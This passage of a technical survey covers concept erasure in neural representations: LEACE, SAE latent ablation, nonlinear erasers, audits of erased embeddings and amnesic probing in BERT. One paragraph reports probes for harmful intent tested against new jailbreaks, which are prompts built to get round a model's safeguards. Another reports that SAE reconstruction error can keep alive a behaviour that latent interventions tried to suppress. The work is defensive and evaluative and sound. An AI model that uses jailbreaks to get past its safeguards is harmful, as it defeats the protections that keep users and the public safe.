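So the error term would be zero if a linear probe on the latents' strengths could predict gender perfectly. Real SAEs satisfy this only roughly, because many are trained with a penalty on the strengths as well as the error, and their latents rarely predict a concept perfectly. The neutrino result was about single latents, so we can't use it to judge how large the remainder is when a probe can combine them all.

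In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on general text and fitted a linear map from activations to their SAE errors. Depending on the SAE and the layer, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. They infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

If n is the part of the error that the map does not explain, then

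$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, Z) = B\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(n, Z).$$

The first term is zero only if B sends the difference between the class means to zero. The percentages Engels and colleagues report cover all directions together, so we can't use them to determine whether this happens for gender or any other particular concept. They do show that the error is far from random noise.

A larger dictionary shrinks the error without removing it. In the middle layers they studied, the linearly predictable part fell as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. When they extrapolated the trend, some linearly predictable error remained even for very large dictionaries. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. Latents from the predictable part scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test than latents from the rest,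 which suggests that the predictable part contains more features the first SAE had not yet learned.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide more direct evidence about a particular concept in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, but probes on the SAE's reconstruction were significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The reconstruction had therefore lost something useful for recognising harmful intent. This doesn't measure Cov(e, Z), since the probes had to generalise to new data, but the result is hard to explain if the error contains nothing about the concept.

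*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that an SAE's reconstruction error can carry enough information to sustain a behaviour that someone tried to suppress by intervening on chosen latents.

### Choosing latents

Researchers choose latents by human judgement, by probe weights or by attribution. Each method can miss latents that leak the concept.

People usually judge a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This can show what the latent responds to, but not which cases it misses. For example, reading these texts for the "S" latent in Gemma would not reveal that it does not fire on "short".

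A probe trained on the latents' strengths can rank them by weight, but a sparse probe is likely to give little weight to a latent that largely duplicates another. Both latents covary with gender, so ablating only the one with the large weight leaves the other's term in the sum. In the harmful-intent experiments, a probe needed about 20 latents to fit even the training data, which suggests how many a concept may need.

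Attribution estimates how much ablating a latent would change the model's output. If F is the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, the estimate for latent j is

$$\alpha_j = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X)\, d_j^{\top}\nabla F(X)\big].$$

The gradient ∇F(X) gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate. In a language model, the attribution estimate sums over all positions in the text. A low attribution does not establish guardedness, because a latent can covary strongly with gender and still have an attribution of zero if the output does not respond to its direction. Selecting latents by attribution would leave such a latent in place, where a probe could read it.

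The reverse problem arises when someone uses a probe or a correlation to predict what an ablation will do to behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. They show that two models can behave identically on every activation that ordinary prompts produce, and so have the same statistics, yet respond differently to an edit that moves activations outside that range.

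A simpler failure occurs when coordinates move together. Suppose an activation is (X, X), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. A probe that reads the first coordinate predicts that raising it by one will raise the output by one. Changing only the first coordinate has no effect at all. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution is always a combination of three terms:

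- The probe's slope across prompts may differ from the model's average sensitivity.
- The edit may change different coordinates from those that vary with the probe's score.
- The model may be more or less sensitive on the prompts where the edit is larger.

The last term is zero for an edit that is the same on every prompt. Ablation removes more where the latent fires more strongly, so the term need not be zero, and it can be large for latents that rarely fire.

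The researchers tested the gradient's and the probe's predictions on four language models and eleven tasks, such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no effect for a latent that fired only at earlier positions.

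In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by a statistical importance test barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

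Guo and colleagues used each score to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights for every combination of model and task. They also changed it more than the sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models.

Scores for individual latents also only imperfectly predict the effect of ablating a set of them. The latents' contributions to the cross-covariance add up at the layer where they are ablated, but their effects on the model's later behaviour may not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of single latents predict the effects of combinations. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, adding up single effects ranked the combinations with a fidelity of 0.59. Including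 interactions between pairs raised this to 0.78.

### No smallest edit

Ablation has no counterpart to the proof that LEACE makes the smallest affine edit. The mean squared edit of an ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{j\in S} f_j(X)\, d_j\Big\|^2,$$

and neither SAE training nor the usual ways of choosing latents minimize this subject to guardedness.

In the actress example, ablating the "woman" latent moves 45% of the points by a distance of 1, so the mean squared edit is 0.45. Applying LEACE to the original activations makes the class means exactly equal with a mean squared edit of only 0.2525. Setting the latent to its average strength of 0.45 instead of zero reduces the ablation's mean squared edit to 0.2475, slightly below LEACE's, but the class means still differ by 0.1 on the gender coordinate.

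Oracle LEACE, the version that sees every label, gives a useful check here, because its mean squared edit is a floor for every eraser that achieves linear guardedness. That floor is

$$p(1-p)\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where p is the share of women and δ is the difference between the class means. In the example this floor is also 0.2525, because LEACE can recover the label exactly. The average-strength ablation falls below the floor, so it can't have guarded gender. An edit above the floor proves nothing, as the 0.45 for ordinary ablation shows.

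An ablation can also remove too much when a latent responds to several concepts, because setting the latent to zero removes its contribution to all of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds such overlaps in SAEs as well as in ordinary neurons. It proposes reducing a latent's activation most at values that clearly indicate the target concept, and less at values that other concepts also produce. This may preserve the other concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that linear probes can't recover the target concept.

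### What ablation offers

The main advantage of ablation is that the dictionary exists before anyone decides what to erase. An SAE may reveal a concept nobody had thought to label, and *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use SAEs to find such concepts. A person can also inspect a latent before removing it, whereas LEACE's direction includes everything that differs on average between the two groups.

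Ablation edits an activation only where a chosen latent fires, so in the actress example it leaves every man's activation unchanged, while LEACE moves all of them. A local edit may do less harm to texts unrelated to the concept, provided that the latent does not fire on them.

Evidence that these advantages help in practice is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites an experiment in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) more effectively than other methods did. The paper's own tests had negative results, but they covered reading concepts rather than removing them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash and Josh write that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler baselines in these tests, even under difficult conditions, and they doubt that reconstruction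 loss is a good guide to an SAE's usefulness.

### Ablation followed by LEACE

A researcher who has labels can ablate first and then fit LEACE to the ablated activations. The LEACE theorem applies to any activations with finite variances, so the final activations are linearly guarded on the data used for the fit. For a two-valued concept, LEACE removes at most one more direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that it removes none if the covariance between the activations and the concept is already zero, so the LEACE step would change nothing if ablation alone had achieved linear erasure.

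The order of the two steps matters because ablating a latent after LEACE can make the class means unequal again. LEACE's output has equal class means, but a latent's strength is a nonlinear function of that output, so its average can still differ between the classes. Ablating the latent would then subtract different average amounts from women and men.

Repairing a small leak can require a surprisingly large edit. Let δ′ be the mean difference that remains after ablation, and R′² the share of the label's variance that the best least-squares probe can still explain. LEACE's additional mean squared edit is

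$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\|\delta'\|^2}{R'^2}.$$

A successful ablation reduces both δ′ and R′². In the actress example, the numerator is only 0.005, but the probe explains 5.3% of the label's variance, so the additional edit is 0.095. LEACE applies the same transformation to every text, whether or not it describes a woman, so it has to remove the whole remaining direction to equalise the averages.

| Biography | Ablation, then LEACE | LEACE alone |
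|---|---|---|
| Man | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.05) |
| Other woman | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, −0.05) |
| Actress | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.95) |
| Mean squared edit from the original | 0.50 | 0.2525 |

The combination moves the points about twice as far as LEACE alone and destroys the information about who is an actress, but it hides gender from every predictor because all the points end up in the same place. After LEACE alone, the rule "woman if the second coordinate is negative" is right 95% of the time. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover accuracy. The complete erasure is specific to this example, and in general the combination guarantees no more than LEACE does.

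Someone who wants only linear guardedness therefore has little reason to ablate latents before applying LEACE. Ablating first makes sense when the latents themselves are the target, for example because someone has found that they represent an unwanted shortcut. LEACE can then remove any linearly decodable information about the concept that remains.

Using LEACE also makes labels necessary again and changes texts on which no ablated latent fired. On data like that of Marks and colleagues, where the professors are male and the nurses are female, LEACE would erase the difference between the professions that the researcher had used ablation to preserve.

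## Probing experiments on erased embeddings

LEACE guarantees that linear probes fail on the data used to compute the erasure. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes or new data, so researchers test these cases by experiment. They usually erase a concept from stored embeddings, train a new probe on the result and score it on examples left out of the probe's training.

### Gender in the BERT biographies

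The experiments in *LEACE* use the biographies, embedded by the last layer of BERT. The paper compares erasers by plotting how accurately a logistic probe predicts gender after erasure against the mean squared distance each eraser moved the embeddings. Only LEACE reduced the probe to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs no gradient-based search.

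They then measured profession accuracy and the gap between men and women, again taken as the root mean square over professions.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Erased embeddings, not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Erased embeddings, refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper describes the classifier in the middle row as also fitted on the erased embeddings, which leaves some doubt about how it was trained. The contrast with refitting only makes sense if the classifier's weights came from the original embeddings. With this classifier, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

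Refitting gained 0.8 points of accuracy and undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

### Why refitting restores much of the gap

A frozen classifier keeps the weights it learned when gender was still available in the embeddings. LEACE removes the part of its scores that depended on the gender direction, and its fixed weights can't adjust to use other features instead. Refitting can adjust the weights this way, and the training loss depends only on how well the classifier predicts professions.

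Global guardedness does little to prevent this when each profession is a small share of the data. Suppose 10% of women and 1% of men are nurses. Let a "nurse" score average 2 for female nurses, 1 for male nurses and 0 for men in other jobs, so that men average 0.01 overall. Women have the same overall average if those in other jobs average about −0.21, so a small shift among them is enough to offset the one-point gap between female and male nurses.

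Training also pushes the classifier towards such a gap. Most nurses in the training data are women, so using a feature typical of female nurses lowers the loss more than using one typical of male nurses. *LEACE* does not test this explanation, but it follows from what the guarantee does not rule out. As shown earlier, refitting the classifier after another projection with the same kernel would hardly change its predictions.

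The 0.084 figure is therefore relevant to someone who inserts LEACE in front of an existing classifier. Someone who publishes erased embeddings for others to train on should expect a figure closer to 0.158.

### Probes trained on a separate sample

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a forum post from a 2023 research programme, illustrates why a probe needs its own training data. The researchers used activations from Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model from Meta, on pairs of short scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other. They split about 13,700 training examples in half, fitted the erasers on one half, and trained a linear classifier on the other half after erasure.

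The classifier's accuracy stayed above 50% after both LEACE and mean projection. When the researchers trained the classifier on the same half of the data as the eraser, its accuracy was about 50%, as the theorem requires.

The difference comes from sampling error in the class means, which can be large because Llama-2-7b embeddings have 4,096 coordinates and each half held only about 6,850 examples. With these numbers and balanced classes, the rough upper limit derived earlier for a linear score on LEACE's output is an AUROC of 0.86, though an actual probe would score well below that.

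The same post shows that a good probe can give a poor direction for erasure. Logistic regression classified the original activations best, with about 83% accuracy, but projecting out its direction made no visible difference to how well a new classifier could learn the concept. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78%, and projecting it out had no visible effect either. Only the mean difference, LEACE and the leading direction of variation between paired scenarios removed much of the information a new classifier could use.

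### Face attributes in CelebA

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies the same precaution to the CelebA photographs. Each of its 85 attribute pairs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, has one attribute as the task and the other as the concept to erase. The researchers fixed the candidate pairs before the main experiment and held out 80% of the people in the dataset until then. In each of five rounds, they fitted the eraser on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second and scored them on a third.

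The embeddings came from four general-purpose image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). The two attackers were a logistic probe and a network with two hidden layers. The ranges below cover the averages for the four models.

| Probe for the concept after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the eraser's fitting data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small network, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

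The score of 0.5 holds by construction, so it can't show whether the embeddings are safe to share. Sampling error alone can explain the linear scores on new people. Each eraser was fitted on 768-dimensional embeddings of roughly 93,000 photographs. With that much data, sampling error can raise the linear score to at most about 0.55 for a balanced attribute and 0.56 for one present in a fifth of the photographs.

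More data would bring the linear scores closer to 0.5, but not the network's score, because the network uses differences that LEACE is not designed to remove. Giving the attackers the task label and scoring them only among photographs with the same label produced similar results, from 0.860 to 0.900. By this measure, the attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing after LEACE.

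Erasing a concept reduced task performance almost only for linear probes. Between 76% and 80% of their loss in AUROC came from comparing photographs that differed in both the concept and the task label. This part of the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 over all concept-task pairs, and 0.031 to 0.039 over the third of pairs in which concept and task were most strongly associated. For networks trained on the task, it was at most 0.003 even in that third.

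*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an approximate formula for predicting this linear loss. Its predictions were off by about 0.003 on average and accounted for 92–96% of the variation between pairs, compared with 41–53% for a regression on the strength of the association alone.

TC-LEACE, which erases the concept within each task class instead of across the dataset, cut this part of the linear loss by about two-thirds among the strongly associated pairs. Among the weakly associated pairs, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant in the planned test after correction for twelve tests.

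### Chest tubes in hospital radiographs

CelebA's attributes are stand-ins for sensitive ones. The other dataset in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is closer to a real release. It contains 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around a lung. The concept to erase is whether the image shows a chest tube, which drains that air and so reveals that the patient has had treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

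The main results use RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. All figures are AUROCs on new patients.

| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
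| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The LEACE embeddings still contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, far above 0.578, the upper end of what attackers achieved when the researchers shuffled the tube labels. A custodian could easily miss this and conclude that the embeddings are safe, because a linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, and the best attack over all images reaches 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

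The all-images score is also misleading for comparing the erasers. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE on it (0.857 against 0.804) because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association that is due to the diagnosis. Within diagnosis groups, the two are about equal.

LEACE's cost to the linear pneumothorax probe was very uneven. Both comparisons below are with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

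| Linear detection of pneumothorax | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Patients with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

On the original embeddings, treated patients were easier to classify than untreated patients, which fits earlier evidence that pneumothorax classifiers use the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, treated patients were much harder to classify. The same pattern appeared in the made-up example of nurses and surgeons, where equalising the group averages pushed female nurses and male surgeons together. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on patients without a tube, so its advantage does not come only from keeping the shortcut.

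With retrained linear probes, the results for SPLINCE, which preserves the embeddings' covariance with the diagnosis, differed from those for LEACE by at most 0.009. A small difference is expected from the theorem about projections with the same kernel.

### Separating sampling error from the limits of the method

Part of the leakage within diagnosis groups comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. To isolate this effect, the researchers also fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, about what guessing would give. But the small network still scored 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

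They also tried an existing method for medical embeddings, which regresses the embeddings on the sensitive attribute and subtracts the fitted part. Apart from a constant shift, this is the formula for Oracle LEACE, so it needs the tube label of every released image. Despite this extra information, the network's AUROC within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944 after the subtraction.

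This happens because the mean difference between patients with and without a tube is largely the difference between having a pneumothorax and not having one. Subtracting it from the embedding of every patient with a tube creates a new difference among patients with the same diagnosis, which an attacker can use to tell who has a tube. The increase appeared with all three image models tested and was as large as 0.142.

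These three comparisons were exploratory, and the preprint lists further limits. The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and the researchers had looked at these data before fixing their hypotheses. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, which left 34 in each test group and between 1 and 9 for choosing between attackers. The researchers therefore chose the attacker by its score over all images, which may understate the leakage within groups. The confidence intervals exclude variation from retraining the probes. The study covers only binary labels and linear erasers.

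### Erasers that target one kind of nonlinear probe

In these tests, a small network can still recover the concept after every linear erasure method, so the natural next step is to design erasure against nonlinear probes. In their work on kernels, Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to nonlinear features of GloVe word embeddings. Because this erases the concept in the nonlinear feature space, they then trained a network to map the result back to ordinary word embeddings.

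Before erasure, every probe tested predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure, probes with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. A polynomial eraser, for example, reduced the matching polynomial probe's accuracy to 59%. A polynomial probe with different settings reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

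Probes with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every eraser, including a linear one. A researcher who tested only that probe would have wrongly concluded that linear erasure protects against nonlinear attackers. Combining several kernels in one eraser didn't help against the network either.

The edits did little other damage. The correlation between word distances and human similarity judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, profession accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. But the nonlinear erasers did no better than the linear one even on a measure of bias that doesn't involve predicting gender. This measure tests how closely male and female first names are associated with scientific and artistic fields, and all the erasers roughly halved the association.

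### Erasers that match whole distributions

Later methods try to make the classes identical in every respect, which would stop all probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection after which the two classes have the same distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the remaining difference by

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y),$$

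where x and x′ are projected embeddings from one class, y and y′ come from the other, and k is a Gaussian measure of similarity between two points. This quantity is zero only if the two distributions coincide. In practice, LEOPARD minimizes an estimate from finite batches, over projections that keep a chosen number of dimensions.

The method struggles to remove strong linear signals by itself, so a second version first applies an orthogonal projection based on LEACE. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers that train a network to do the erasing. On the biographies, both the attackers and the profession predictors were small neural networks. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

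| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |

This is much better protection than kernel erasure gave, but profession accuracy falls by 14 to 29 points. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are associated. But a two-valued label carries at most one bit of information, so the methods are probably discarding more than independence from gender requires.

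A test on tweets with balanced race and sentiment labels supports the same conclusion. FaRM and KRaM lowered race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on this dataset. The version that starts from LEACE left race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD using only linear projections, which have to remove many dimensions to hide a concept that the embeddings encode nonlinearly.

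The ranking of erasure methods also depends on the score. Besides probe accuracy, the experiments measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels with a probe's help. A larger number means the labels are harder to learn from the embeddings. On the biographies, FaRM had the largest description length, although the versions of LEOPARD that start from LEACE had lower probe accuracy.

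Stronger erasure also narrowed the gap between men and women for newly trained profession classifiers. With 250 dimensions kept, the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.106, a 32% reduction, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. After LEACE, the refitted classifier's gap fell by about 20%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. This comparison is rough because one classifier is linear and the other is a neural network.

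Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce the erased embedding and a decoder to rebuild the original from it. The decoder also receives the concept label, so the encoder has no need to store it. If e is the encoder and d the decoder, the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|X - d(e(X), Z)\big\|^2 + \lambda\, D\big(e(X), Z\big).$$

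D is a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only when the erased embedding and the concept are independent, and λ sets its weight. The paper proves that perfect reconstruction and independence together would protect the concept against every predictor while keeping as much other information as possible.

The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the concept. The biographies violate this assumption because profession and gender are associated. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised and report that small departures from it do little damage in a simulation. They also state that training is not guaranteed to meet the theorem's conditions, so we still need dependence tests and nonlinear probes.

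In those tests on the biographies, the paper reports that its method leaks less gender information than Obliviator, the kernel-based method of Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, at the same profession accuracy. The comparison includes a version of Obliviator trained with profession labels, which the new method does not use. If other groups reproduce this, much of the accuracy that nonlinear erasers lost on the biographies was due to flaws in those methods and was not necessary for removing gender information.

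### What an audit has to include

An audit needs to divide the people in the dataset into at least three separate groups, one for fitting the eraser, one for training the attackers and one for scoring them. If the owner will fit the eraser on exactly the embeddings to be released, the audit should do the same, because the linear leakage can be much smaller in that case.

The attackers should include a small neural network and preferably a type of probe that the eraser was not designed to stop. Each attacker should also be run with shuffled concept labels to measure how high it can score by chance. That level was 0.52 on CelebA and 0.58 on the radiographs, so a score of 0.55 would be evidence of leakage on CelebA but within the range of chance on the radiographs.

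When the embeddings have an intended task, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* recommends giving the attacker the task label and reporting its score within each task class, alongside its score from the label alone. A weighted average can hide leakage in a small class, so the audit should also report the number of examples for each combination of task class and concept value.

To check how useful the erased embeddings still are, the auditor should train new linear and nonlinear task classifiers and recompute any fairness measure on them. Testing only the old classifier would have missed nearly half of the remaining gap in the biographies, and testing only a linear one would have greatly overstated the damage to the radiograph embeddings.

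An audit of this kind can show that a release leaks information, but it can't rule out that an untested attack would succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore suggests that custodians who have to worry about nonlinear attackers use either nonlinear erasure within task classes, though it offers no method for this, or controls outside the embeddings, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

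## Interventions inside running language models

Researchers can put edited activations back into a language model, let the remaining layers process them, and examine the model's output. Unlike a probe, this method can show whether the model relies on a concept, though the edit may also cause unrelated damage.

### How later layers recover an erased concept

LEACE makes linear probes fail on the activations it edits, but the next layer of a language model is not linear. If that layer computes |X₁ + X₂| in the two-coordinate product example, a linear probe on its output recovers the concept perfectly.

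An erased concept can also return from neighbouring words. Each word has its own activation, and erasing a label such as part of speech from a word's own activation does not erase it from the activations around it. For example, the activation of "the" can indicate that a noun or adjective follows, and attention, which moves information between words, can copy this to the next word.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how well BERT recovers erased information in later layers. They used INLP to erase coarse part-of-speech tags at one layer, let the model continue, and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes were 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than probes on the untouched model after erasure in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points less accurate after erasure in higher layers.

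The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word whose tag they had erased. After erasure at the second layer, probes at later layers were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. A likely reason is that a visible word's identity partly survives the erasure of its tag, so later layers can recover the tag from it. INLP may also have missed some linear traces that later layers amplified.

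### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing is mainly a test of whether a model uses a property. Elazar and colleagues erased six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They also ran two controls. One removed as many random directions as the erasure had. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether the missing property explained the drop in accuracy.

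In the results below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy without any edit was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
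| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did not lower the model's accuracy, so the output layer does not seem to use them. The coarse tags are the clearest case of information that the model does use, because removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by only four or five points. The result for dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject) is hard to interpret because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions ruins the model.

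The errors also suggest that coarse part-of-speech tags matter to BERT's predictions. With the target word hidden, erasing the tags lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

### Which layer uses part of speech

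*LEACE* repeats the experiment on BERT with visible words and 18 part-of-speech tags, editing one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and caused its largest drop in accuracy at layer 11. The corrected figure for BERT's accuracy without any edit is 92.8%. The original figure, 89.2%, had transposed digits, which made erasing random directions appear to improve the model.

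The change from layer 6 to layer 11 probably reflects the number of dimensions INLP removes, 360 compared with 17 for LEACE. The random control in this experiment removed only 18 directions, so it can't show how much damage removing 360 would do at each layer. Elazar and colleagues compared INLP with removing an equal number of random directions, and they too found that layer 11 mattered most when the word was visible. LEACE therefore gives this result without the correction for the number of dimensions that INLP needed.

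That answer depends on the input. Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training task.

### Mean projection and LEACE compared with INLP

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full procedure with all three erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows word accuracy after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets. Accuracy without any edit was 94.1%.

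| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more harm than erasing random directions. For INLP, erasing random directions did more harm in two of the three cases, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link there.

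However, the control for dependency labels removed more than INLP did. INLP removed 779 directions from a space with 768 coordinates, which is possible only because many of them overlapped, and the rank of the activations fell by 629. But 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the control left nothing. The 4.7% accuracy is presumably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time. INLP removed too much for the test to be informative, so the comparison does not show that INLP's directions matter less than random ones.

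The result for fine tags also depended on when INLP stopped. It removed 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the new one. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors such as the probes' starting weights. With more directions removed, the random control fell from 56% to 5%, and the original finding disappeared.

Mean projection and LEACE remove the same linear information because they have the same kernel, but erasing dependency labels lowered performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. About half of the drop with mean projection was therefore avoidable and came from how far it moved the activations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less compute. That is reasonable for detecting an effect, but LEACE is better for estimating its size.

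When the researchers restored the correct labels and trained a new output layer, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for both mean projection and LEACE. The theorem about retrained linear heads implies that the two should be almost equal here. After INLP, accuracy reached only 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine tags, so INLP had destroyed other useful information. Some of the recovery may come from the retraining rather than the restored labels. The results are from single runs on one model, although the researchers say that other runs gave similar results.

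### When the output does not change

A model may use a concept even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tested this on a task where the relevant features are known. The model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another when only a noun differs. "Ann saw a dog" implies "Ann saw an animal", but "Ann saw no dog" does not imply "Ann saw no animal". The answer depends only on how the nouns are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

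INLP reduced probes for both features to about chance accuracy, but most models' task accuracy barely changed. The researchers then erased the correct answer. In one version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, a linear probe's accuracy for the answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, while the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. In another version, the model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

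Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions to affect the classifier. The model's final classifier may also use the activations nonlinearly. If it were linear, it would itself be a linear probe with 78% accuracy, and the trained probes would have missed a good boundary. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a hidden layer, so nonlinear use is plausible. In that case, an eraser aimed at linear probes can leave the model still able to use the concept.

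As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues propose "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions INLP found and discards the rest. In their experiments, this gave results closer to what they expected from the task's known structure.

### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can rebuild a concept, one response is to erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable because removing so many dimensions at every layer turns the model's output into gibberish. With LEACE, the procedure is:

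1. Run the training text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited activations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that result, and repeat up to the last layer.

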